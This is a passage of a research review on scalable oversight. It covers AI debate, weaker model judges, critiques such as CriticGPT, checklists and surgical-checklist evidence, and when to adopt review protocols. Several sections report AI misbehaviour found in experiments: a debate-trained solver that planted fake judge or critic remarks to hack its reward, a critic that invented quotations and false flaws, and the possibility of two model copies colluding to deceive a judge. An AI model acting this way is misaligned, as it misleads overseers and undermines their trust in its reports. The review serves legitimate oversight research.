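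A truthful debater can also lose because of how its opponent argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how one side presented its case moved 369 human judges towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. That is nearly as much as Carro and colleagues' participants gained from reading a debate.

### Weaker models as judges

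Human judges are slow and expensive, so most plans for using debate at scale have a model as the judge. Carro and colleagues had eight models, all weaker than the debaters, judge their debates. The table shows the share of correct verdicts when the researchers had not told the models what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
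| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically clear. The larger models had little to gain, because the facts were probably in their training data. The three smallest had plenty of room to improve but did worse, partly because they favoured whichever argument they read first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the truthful argument came first and 42% when it came second, so always putting the truthful argument first would have made debate appear to help Llama.

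The researchers then told the models to imitate a mistaken person by starting from a false belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%, even though GPT-5.2 had benefited most from debate without this instruction. The prompt asked each model to stay in character but also to change its mind if given strong reasons. The results may therefore reflect how models handle conflicting instructions more than how they weigh arguments.

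Rahman and colleagues got more favourable results. Debate beat consultancy for every model judge they tried, by 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o reached 69.8% after a debate, about the same as people, and 78.5% when it played a person with a participant's background and opinions and the debaters knew that profile. One likely reason for the difference is that their debaters could quote scientific sources. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when they have to revise a belief.

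*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested weaker judges more systematically, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A strong model solved each problem and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed and argued for its own view. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. Neither model had to argue for an answer it had judged wrong. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its own solution without a critic, which is much closer to how people use AI systems than a setup where a consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time.

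They measured verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Where $a$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, $b$ the wrong answers it rejects, $c$ the wrong answers it accepts and $d$ the right answers it rejects,

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+c+d} + \frac{2b}{2b+c+d}\right)$$

A judge that accepts everything from a system that is right 75% of the time has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

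| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain from adding a critic, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

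For the three pairings that benefited, the judge accepted wrong answers seven to ten percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the kind of improvement that matters most for oversight. The size of the gain depends on the instructions, since a simpler prompt cut it from 14.0 to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen models.

The critic added nothing in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution far less often once it had a critic's opinion to read, and tended to summarise that opinion instead of testing it. The office manager could easily defer in the same way to a critique that sounds expert. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it judges answers better than the judge does and the judge verifies the critic's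 claims. They recommend checking both conditions before using debate.

That is sensible advice, but they derived the rule from the same five pairings it explains, and they call it a hypothesis. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal put more emphasis on the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026 to include mathematics problems, they say that debate helps when the judge is above a threshold of capability. Both explanations could be partly right, but they can also conflict, because a stronger judge is more likely to pass the threshold but leaves the critic with a smaller lead. The threshold can't simply be the ability to solve the problems, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic puzzle in eight and still benefited from debate.

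Elasky and colleagues found no measurable change in the judge's performance when they removed the rebuttals. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a company using similar models for similar tasks could pay for one critique and skip the rest of the debate. This raises some doubt about the usual explanation that debate works because each side's replies gradually expose the weaker case. The result may be different for tasks where the judge can't check the critic's point by looking at the answer.

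Some researchers also use "debate" to mean several judges discussing a verdict among themselves. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models criticise and revise each other's verdicts, and found that accuracy fell in every configuration they tested. This result is a reason to be careful with panels of judges, but it has little bearing on Irving and colleagues' proposal, because no model in the procedure is assigned to defend or attack an answer.

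### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a training method, in which the judge's verdict becomes the model's reward. Even tedious debates could therefore be useful if training on them improved the model's answers.

The first attempts at debate training taught models to argue more effectively for assigned sides. One in 2023 did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Samuel Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) reports an improvement. Neither experiment tested whether debate training makes a model better at answering questions by itself.

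Kenton and colleagues tested a form of debate in August 2026. A model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received a hard mathematics problem, reasoned in private and wrote out a solution. A second copy of the model read the solution and wrote a critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and decided whether the final answer was right. It judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts, and the critic's was the remainder, so six favourable verdicts gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training made the model more likely to repeat what earned a high reward in each role, while the judge stayed the same. In the comparison runs, the judge saw the solution without a critique.

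The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, a difference that made up 45% of the performance gap. After the peak, accuracy fell without a critic but held steady with one. The judge got only about 67% of the same problems right on its own, so in both cases it trained a model that surpassed it.

The practical advantage of debate is probably larger than the small gain at the peak. A company training a model on tasks without known answers would see only the judge's approval, which doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall. The company might well continue training long past the peak, where debate would be much safer.

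The judge's verdicts also stayed accurate for longer when a critic was present. Without one, the solver learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions had them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

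In early runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the paper that accuracy then collapsed. They solved the problem by penalising critiques longer than a set limit, which was between 50 and 150 words in different runs. They now think that a model trained through debate will learn to exploit its judge unless something restrains the debaters. The limit also makes it harder for the critic to explain errors that need more than 150 words.

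Even with the limit, the critic was not honest. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and used capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Instructions to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because training rewarded it for attacking them. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who must make the strongest possible case for one side. They accept that it may lie, as long as the solver's answers improve.

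Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and made false accusations, which the judge often believed. Letting the solver write a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals had made no difference with the normal judge. This fits fairly well with Elasky and colleagues' finding that capable judges gain nothing from rebuttals, and suggests that rebuttals are worthwhile mainly when the judge is very weak.

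Simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking than showing it one, and making the solver number its steps lowered its peak accuracy. A critic that did not learn along with the solver was no better than no critic. This makes sense if the solver keeps finding new ways to mislead the judge that a fixed critic can't learn to expose.

The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but it soon learned in training to solve the problems correctly, since that was the easier way to win. They describe this as a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to overcome than a goal acquired during earlier training. Debate gives a useful signal only if both sides are trying to win, and two copies of a model with the same hidden aim might cooperate to deceive the judge. The researchers therefore propose training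 models through debate before such aims develop.

Debate training needed more steps to reach its peak than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues had to quarter the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and only half of each batch of examples trained the solver. They used competition mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but debate would be most valuable for tasks whose answers nobody can check, such as open-ended research. A persuasive falsehood may be harder to expose in those tasks. The researchers hope that debate will also stop models from learning dishonest habits when a judge mistakenly rewards cheating, but their experiment measured mathematical accuracy and did not test for dishonesty more broadly.

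A similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026 had a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but reward hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They emphasise that Wells's team used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve. They think this is why the team had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Kenton's model still had a lot to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions. That may explain the different results, but the experiments also used different models and training methods, and neither isolates the cause.

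The solver's accuracy improved in both experiments, although the judge became less reliable in one of them. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they weakened the judge and told both debaters to mislead it. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debates, but the solver reached about the same peak accuracy. A critic that attacks everything can still train a solver to write solutions that are hard to attack, and correct solutions usually are. This must have a limit, because a solver would learn nothing from a judge that rejected every solution. The collapse in the runs with unlimited critiques suggests that a strong critic can push a judge towards rejecting everything.

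### Three claims about debate

Someone who says that debate works may mean that it helps people decide, helps weaker models decide, or improves training. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The claim that debate helps people has reasonable support, with gains of seven to ten points in two quite different experiments. Neither experiment compared debate with an assistant that gives its own best answer, so they don't show that a company should replace such an assistant with a debate. Whether debate helps a weaker model depends so much on the models that a company should test the pair it plans to use. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 began with almost the same accuracy, but the same debates helped one and probably harmed the other.

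The claim about training has the most interesting evidence but also the narrowest, since it comes mainly from mathematics problems. This claim is also the easiest to misapply. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to quibble and exaggerate because it was rewarded for doing so. If a company showed that critic's critiques to human reviewers, the reviewers could make worse decisions, even if the same critiques had trained a better solver.

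## What the evidence shows about critiques and checklists

The office manager could send a critique of the AI system's answer back to the system and ask for a better answer, or she could read it herself before deciding whether to accept the original. A critique can work for one use and not the other. If it contains one good objection and two bad ones, a system that knows contract law may act on the good one and ignore the rest, while the manager may not be able to tell them apart. Checklists have the same two uses. Better outputs are easier to measure than better verdicts because nobody has to recruit judges, and people often cite better outputs as evidence of better oversight. Microsoft's higher accuracy score for Researcher, for example, covered the reports, not users' verdicts on them.

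### Critiques that improve the answer

Saunders and colleagues had models revise their own summaries. Large models improved their summaries more after reading a critique than by trying again without one, provided the researchers generated several critiques and kept a good one. Small models did not improve their summaries.

Revision can also make answers worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model judge reports which requirements an answer fails to meet, and a model then revises the answer. Before revision, 85.1% of answers passed. When the judge lacked information it needed, the pass rate fell to 73.1% after one round of revision and 68.3% after three. When the judge was well informed, the rate rose by 7.5 points over three rounds. Revising without a report raised it to 89.9%, so the well-informed judge's reports added only about three points. Both kinds of report led to similar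 numbers of repairs, but the poorly informed judge's reports did harm because the model also changed things that had been right.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a 2026 post by Gould and colleagues, tests what rounds of criticism add when a weak judge chooses the answer. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge model scored every pair. The researchers then calculated how often the judge's top choice among up to 20 solutions was correct. On programming problems without a critic, choosing from more solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct choices. Adding a critique prevented this decline in correctness. Adding a rebuttal from the solver improved results further on programming and visual puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs. Picking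 the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made no clear difference.

The main experiments used only 28 problems, chosen because Sonnet often failed them. They also measured the quality of the chosen solutions, not the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. Gould and colleagues point out that the solutions can improve even if the verdicts don't. A judge that approves many wrong solutions will still tend to pick correct ones if it scores those slightly higher on average. That is enough for selecting or training a model, but it would not reassure a manager who has only one answer to judge.

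*RAudit* (2026) measures the net effect of criticism on a model's answers by counting those that change from wrong to right and subtracting those that change from right to wrong. Five models answered 1,000 problems about cause and effect, and two other models, GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2, scored the same responses. For some of the five, criticism seemed to help according to one scorer but not the other. A company testing its own critique step could therefore get a favourable result by using a weak model as the grader.

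### What OpenAI's critics did for reviewers

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries. People with critiques found about 50% more flaws in ordinary summaries and were 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries written to mislead them. The second result is more convincing because the researchers knew the flaw was there.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors hid subtle bugs in the code and described each one. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though these contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example. The test did not favour the critic,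 because the people who hid the bugs had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They also found that its critiques included trivial complaints and nonexistent bugs much more often than human critiques did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results contained fewer false claims and were about as thorough, so people can catch some of its mistakes.

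Another of their tests looks more like a test of verdicts. They ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT probably did find errors that the first contractor had missed. But the reviewers saw only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and they read its objections before judging. Some may have been persuaded by wrong objections, and nobody knew the correct ratings.

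McAleese and colleagues report a direct test of verdicts in an appendix. They took hard programming problems and paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was which, without running the code. The results were "broadly negative", with AI critiques giving them no significant help. The researchers think the critic was too weak for the task, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but had given the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was also an early version, and a better one might well have helped, but this was the only experiment in the paper that scored people's verdicts against the truth. In their review of earlier work, Elasky and colleagues cite the paper for the flaws that critics find and the problems they invent, but don't mention this result.

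### How a critic can find more faults and lower accuracy

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI-written answers, of which 200 are faulty. Working alone, she rejects 80 of the faulty answers and 40 of the sound ones. Then her company gives her a critic. It identifies the real fault in 60 of the 120 faulty answers she would have accepted, and she rejects 40 of them as a result. It also reports a nonexistent fault in 140 of the 760 sound answers she would have accepted, and she rejects 56 of those. Her other verdicts stay the same.

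| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers rejected, out of 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Sound answers rejected, out of 800 | 40 | 96 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 1,000 | 840 | 824 |

She now catches 50% more faulty answers. She is also fairly good at judging the critic, since she believes 67% of its real objections and only 40% of its invented ones. Her accuracy still falls, from 84% to 82.4%, because there are so many more sound answers for the critic to attack. The change in accuracy is

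$$\Delta A = f\,\Delta r - (1-f)\,\Delta e = 0.2 \times 0.20 - 0.8 \times 0.07 = -0.016$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that are faulty, $\Delta r$ is the rise in the share of faulty answers she rejects, and $\Delta e$ is the rise in the share of sound answers she rejects. The critic raises her accuracy only if more than about 26% of the answers are faulty. An experimenter who made half of them faulty would report a gain of 6.5 points.

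The critic still reduces total harm if a missed fault is more than 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm, because it prevents 40 missed faults and causes 56 false alarms.

AI reviews of scientific papers have a similar mixture of strengths and faults. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, but they were less accurate. The human reviewer's points were correct 92.3% of the time, and the AI reviewers' rates were six to ten percentage points lower. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) examines 20 papers on computer architecture. AI reviews covered most of what the human reviewers had said, especially the severe criticisms, and also raised many points that no human had. The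 researchers count these extra points as false alarms, though some could be real faults that the human reviewers missed. Neither the coverage nor the number of false alarms was clearly related to the papers' outcomes.

Asking people what they think of AI reviews doesn't settle whether the reviews improve judgment. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that after the AAAI-26 conference gave authors and reviewers an AI review of each paper, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria. Among the reviewers and organisers who answered, 47% thought the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had overlooked something a human would have caught; both views could easily be correct.

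A better approach is to score critics on both faulty and sound work. For each collection of papers, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses 45 copies with planted errors and 15 clean copies. The researchers use three models to check whether a review found a planted error, and they examine complaints about the clean copies separately. This gives the two rates needed to choose a critic: how often it finds real errors and how often it raises false alarms. To predict the effect on verdicts, a company would also need to know how often its reviewers believe the critic when it is wrong.

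An experiment with AI-generated advertisements suggests that reviewers may often accept false criticism from AI. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers looked for mistakes in 120 short video ads, aided by AI judges that flagged possible problems. The reviewers accepted 75% of the flags about how the product looked, but labels from people who hadn't seen any flags supported only 46% of those flags. If 46 of every 100 flags are real, reviewers who accept 75 must be accepting at least 29 false ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the people working without flags could have missed real mistakes, and the researchers say they can't tell how much of the acceptance was misplaced trust.

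The flags also made the reviewers more alike. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a newcomer did when neither could see the flags, but about as many as the rest of the team when the flags were visible. This would be a reduction in noise only if the reviewers had also become more accurate, and they may just have been copying the same judge.

### Whether critiques improve verdicts

The most encouraging results come from models judging other models. In the three of Elasky and colleagues' pairings that benefited from a critic, the judges' F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers and by four to seven points for right answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers the judges reject with the share of their rejections that are justified. This pattern is the opposite of the one in the reviewer example, probably because the critics were free to agree with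 a solution.

A critic that can tell whether a solution is right may still fail to lead a judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers to mathematics problems, while leaving the solver unchanged. The critic learned to identify correct solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. If so, improving the critic would help little without a better judge.

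Critiques can be wrong, so another proposal is to critique them too. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests this by having people judge other people's answers, then critiques of those answers, then critiques of the critiques. Evaluation was more effective at the higher levels for a similar amount of effort. But people also wrote the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge can follow a chain of criticism about something beyond her understanding.

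### A list of what to check

The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* is the best test of written guidance for human judges. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks on the same four subjects as in the first experiment. For each question, participants gave a probability for each option, read an answer by an early version of GPT-4 with its reasons, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. As before, the AI system was right 75% of the time, and participants knew only that it was usually right.

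A random half also received a list of questions to research, written by the same model and ranked by priority. One task was to pick the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, and the list's top priorities were to look up both versions of it, which was probably the best advice it could give.

Experts who reviewed the lists beforehand found that, whenever the AI's answer was wrong, at least one item seemed likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But they thought only about half of the high-priority items, and 40% of all items, would help. Reviewers would have approved the lists if they required only that each contain some useful advice, but might have hesitated if they considered how much of the advice was useful.

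| | Accuracy with lists | Accuracy without lists | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (106 people) | 0.73 | 0.74 | .19 |
| First wave (67 people) | 0.72 | 0.74 | .027 |
| Second wave (39 people) | 0.75 | 0.74 | .54 |

The lists did not help. The averages and spread of scores give a 95% interval for their effect of roughly −3 to +1 percentage points, so a gain large enough to justify the trouble is very unlikely on questions like these. This negative result is much firmer than those from most experiments on ACH.

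The evidence that the lists did harm is weaker. The separate analysis of the two waves was exploratory, and conditions changed between them. In the second wave, people earned a $15 bonus for each right answer and no longer had to use the full 20 minutes. These changes may have encouraged everyone to research more carefully, or the group may have been too small to reveal a difference. But a planned analysis of everyone's probabilities also found that people with lists moved less towards the correct answer (p = .010).

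An exploratory analysis suggests why. When the AI system was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer by about the same amount, but when it was right, people with lists moved towards it less. The lists seem to have worked like a general warning against overconfidence, making people more doubtful without helping them doubt the wrong answers in particular. The researchers also suggest that the lists may have distracted people from their own line of enquiry.

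People in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Most wrong answers contain many true statements. The office manager could confirm that the withdrawal arrived on Thursday and the acceptance on Saturday, and each confirmation would make "no contract" look more reliable. Recchia and colleagues think something like this happened to their participants, including those who could earn a bonus.

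Together, the participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research, and their verdicts were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Their scores were also unusually close together. If each person without a list had an independent 74% chance of judging each question correctly, the scores would have a standard deviation of about six points. The actual figure was four, as one would expect if most people were following the same source.

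Ten other people did the task without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the AI's answer first makes good researchers do worse and poor ones do better. Ten people are too few to establish that, and they were recruited separately, but it would be worth testing. If it's true, a company could ask its best reviewers to research a question before they read the AI's answer.

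### Checklists and structured techniques for models

Checklists have worked well for training models. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) turned each user's instruction into a list of requirements. An AI judge scored responses on each item, with help from small programs where a requirement was easy to test, and the combined score became the reward. A model with seven billion parameters improved on all five benchmarks, including gains of four points on FollowBench and six on InFoBench, which test how well models follow instructions. InFoBench itself breaks instructions into yes-or-no questions, so a model trained on checklists has some advantage there. The results are good evidence that training with checklists can make models follow instructions better, but they don't show that a person or model gives better verdicts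 when using a checklist.

Furuhashi and colleagues tested that second claim in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They generated checklists in six ways and gave them to model judges of eight sizes. Using a checklist on selected questions tended to improve agreement with human ratings when the judge compared two responses, but the benefit was less consistent when it scored a single response. Some checklist items had little connection with the human ratings even though they matched criteria that people had written. People may not apply their own criteria consistently, in which case a checklist could improve a judge's verdicts while lowering its agreement with human ratings.

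A judge's accuracy can also depend on when it gives its reasons. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares model judges that write a critique before their verdict, after it or not at all. In five of eight settings, verdicts were most accurate when the critique came afterwards. A model produces its text in order, so a critique written after the verdict can't have informed it, although a model that reasons privately may have reached the same points first. This result casts doubt on the common assumption that a judge will decide better if it has to spell out the faults first.

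Laddha and colleagues found that whether reasoning step by step improves a model's verdicts depends on the subject. On mathematics, eight of 13 small models were more accurate when they gave a verdict in a few words than when they reasoned first. On tests of common sense and general knowledge, eight of the 13 did better with reasoning, and one improved from 71% to 95% on a test of what pronouns refer to. However, the models could see the correct answer, so their task was closer to marking an exam than to overseeing a system that knows more than they do.

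*RTLC* (2026) adapts a technique meant for human learners, the physicist Richard Feynman's advice to learn something by explaining it simply. A model goes through stages of research and teaching, produces several candidate verdicts, and then criticises them to choose a final one. The paper reports higher accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult judging tasks, without any further training of the model. It also gives a lower limit on accuracy:

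$$A \geq q\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

Here $p$ is the chance that one candidate is right, $N$ is the number of candidates, and $q$ is the chance that the critic returns the right verdict when at least one candidate has it. If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.75, three candidates guarantee an accuracy of about 70%, and no larger number can guarantee more than 75% without a better critic. The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which they aren't when one model writes them all. If the model misinterprets a question, it may make the same mistake in every candidate.

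Recchia and colleagues tried a more demanding procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke long answers into separate claims that a web search could check. An automated system then looked for support for each claim, and Claude used the results to reach a verdict. This procedure did no better than asking a model the question directly.

Experiments that give a model Heuer's eight steps and score its verdicts against ground truth are hard to find. The case for using ACH as a prompt therefore rests mostly on its design, as did the case for teaching it to analysts. A model might follow the steps more faithfully than the British analysts, only five of whom used the scoring rule, but that may not be an advantage because the rule leaves out supporting evidence. A fair test would compare the ACH prompt with a simple request to consider alternatives, allowing equal reasoning for both.

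### What surgical checklists add

People who recommend checklists often cite surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. The team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the list, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

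These changes are impressive, but there were no hospitals without the checklist for comparison. The teams had also agreed to take part in a safety project and knew researchers were watching. Other improvements at the same hospitals could explain some of the difference.

Urbach and colleagues (2014) conducted a larger study of surgical checklists after hospitals in Ontario adopted them. They compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number afterwards, at 101 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. That rules out anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw, but not a smaller benefit that would still save many lives across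 a province.

In 2015 Haugen and colleagues published the stepped-wedge trial from Norway, in which five surgical specialties at two hospitals began using the checklist in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Overall deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could have been due to chance. With only five groups, the random timing offers limited protection against confounding from other changes at the hospitals.

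Compliance may explain much of the disagreement. Ontario required hospitals to report how often they used a checklist, and the hospitals reported using it for nearly every operation. But staff can complete the form even if the surgeon didn't stop or the nurse didn't feel able to speak. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed because teams had not really used it. The Norwegian and international projects put more effort into introducing the checklist and observing what happened.

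This explanation is plausible, but it calls for the same caution as the claim that ACH fails only when analysts misuse it. Comparing patients whose teams completed the list with patients whose teams didn't can't show whether it is correct. Van Klei and colleagues made such a comparison at a Dutch hospital in 2012. Patients with a fully completed list had less than half the odds of dying of patients treated before the list was introduced, while those with a partly completed list did no better than the earlier patients. But a team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death has less time for a list, so the patients with completed lists may have been at lower risk to begin with.

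Whatever its cause, Ontario's result is probably the more relevant one for someone about to make a checklist compulsory. Reviewers can easily tick a box beside every AI-written question without checking the answer.

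## Deciding whether to use a protocol before the results are in

A trial like the one for code-review critiques takes months to plan and run. Engineers have to keep approving AI-written changes in the meantime, and somebody has to decide whether they should see the critiques.

### The case for starting now

People approve the work of AI systems every day, with or without a protocol. Waiting for proof that a protocol helps therefore means continuing with unaided approval, which usually hasn't been shown to work either. Managers who insist on evidence before adding a critique step have seldom asked for evidence that reviewers do well without one. Measurements of unaided approval have sometimes been alarming. In one case, Anthropic's testers let through more than 86% of the plainly dangerous commands.

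A trial's result can also be out of date by the time the trial ends. If the company replaces its coding model every few months, a six-month trial may give a precise result for a system that nobody uses any more.

Some protocols are easy to adopt and reverse. A company can switch on a short AI-written critique in an afternoon and switch it off just as quickly. Early use also leaves records. If a faulty change crashes a service, engineers can look up whether the critique flagged the fault and whether the reviewer dismissed it. Without the critique, they might know only that someone approved the change.

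Finally, a demand for proof can become a reason to do nothing. Every trial has some weakness, so a manager who doesn't want to pay for oversight can always ask for a larger or more realistic one. Heuer said in 2010 that he would be inclined to ignore an unrealistic test of ACH and keep using the technique. An opponent of oversight can use the same reasoning to ignore a test and continue without a protocol.

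### The case for waiting

A protocol can make a company feel safe enough to drop a safeguard that was working. Suppose one reviewer catches 40% of faulty changes and a second, working independently, catches 40% of those the first misses, so 36% get through. The company introduces a critique that raises the first reviewer's catch rate to 50%, and decides it no longer needs the second reviewer. Now 50% of faulty changes get through, even though the critique works. If the critique had done nothing and the company had still dropped the second reviewer, 60% would get through.

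Supporters of early use can rightly reply that the mistake was to remove the second reviewer, and that the company should keep both the reviewer and the critique. But the company may have wanted the critique so that it could stop paying for a second reviewer.

The time a protocol takes from reviewers is easier to predict. If 200 engineers each review six changes a day and spend five minutes reading each critique, the reading takes 100 hours a day. The code-review trial would take about 1,220 hours, so after a little over 12 working days, reading critiques would have taken as much time as the trial. Supporters can answer that limiting critiques to the riskiest changes would reduce this time considerably. That limit would also be sensible during a trial.

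Early use can make a later trial impossible. Once every engineer reads critiques, there is no comparison group, and even engineers who stop reading them may remember the kinds of problems the critic pointed out. Something similar may have happened in intelligence, where Heuer's warnings had been required reading for so long that untrained analysts already drew tables like his. A company can avoid this problem and learn from early use if, from the first day, it gives critiques to a randomly chosen half of its engineers or uses a staged rollout.

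Rules also tend to outlast the reasons for them. A critic that helps reviewers today may stop helping once the coding model improves, but by then the company may have trained its staff to use critiques and promised customers that it uses them. Explaining to an auditor why the company removed a safety step is much harder for a manager than switching off the software. An expiry date helps because the company then has to decide to keep the step.

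Most opponents of early adoption are asking for a test, which is a fair reply to the complaint that they would do nothing. But the reply depends on someone running the test, and the intelligence agencies taught structured techniques for years without funding much testing of them.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose a company thinks a protocol has a 40% chance of helping, a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of making judgment worse. It measures the consequences in thousands of dollars per month. A helpful protocol gains 10, a useless one loses 1 in reviewers' time, and a harmful one loses 10. The expected value of using it untested for a month is

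$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times (-10) = 1.6$$

Over a single month, the company should use the protocol, because using it is worth more than zero and not using it is worth zero. Nothing the company learned from a test could help it within that month.

Over ten months, untested use is worth 16. If the company instead waits one month for a test that always gives the right answer, and then uses the protocol only if it helps, the expected value before paying for the test is

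$$9 \times 0.4 \times 10 = 36$$

Testing is worth so much because the company would otherwise have kept paying for the protocol in the 60% of cases where it is useless or harmful. Even over two months, waiting for a test is worth $4,000, compared with $3,200 for untested use. Over ten months, the company could spend up to $20,000 on the test and still come out ahead.

Using the protocol during the test is even better, with a value of 1.6 + 36 = 37.6 if nearly everyone can use it while a small group takes part in the test. If half of the reviewers have to go without it for the month, the value is 36.8, which is still higher than the value of waiting.

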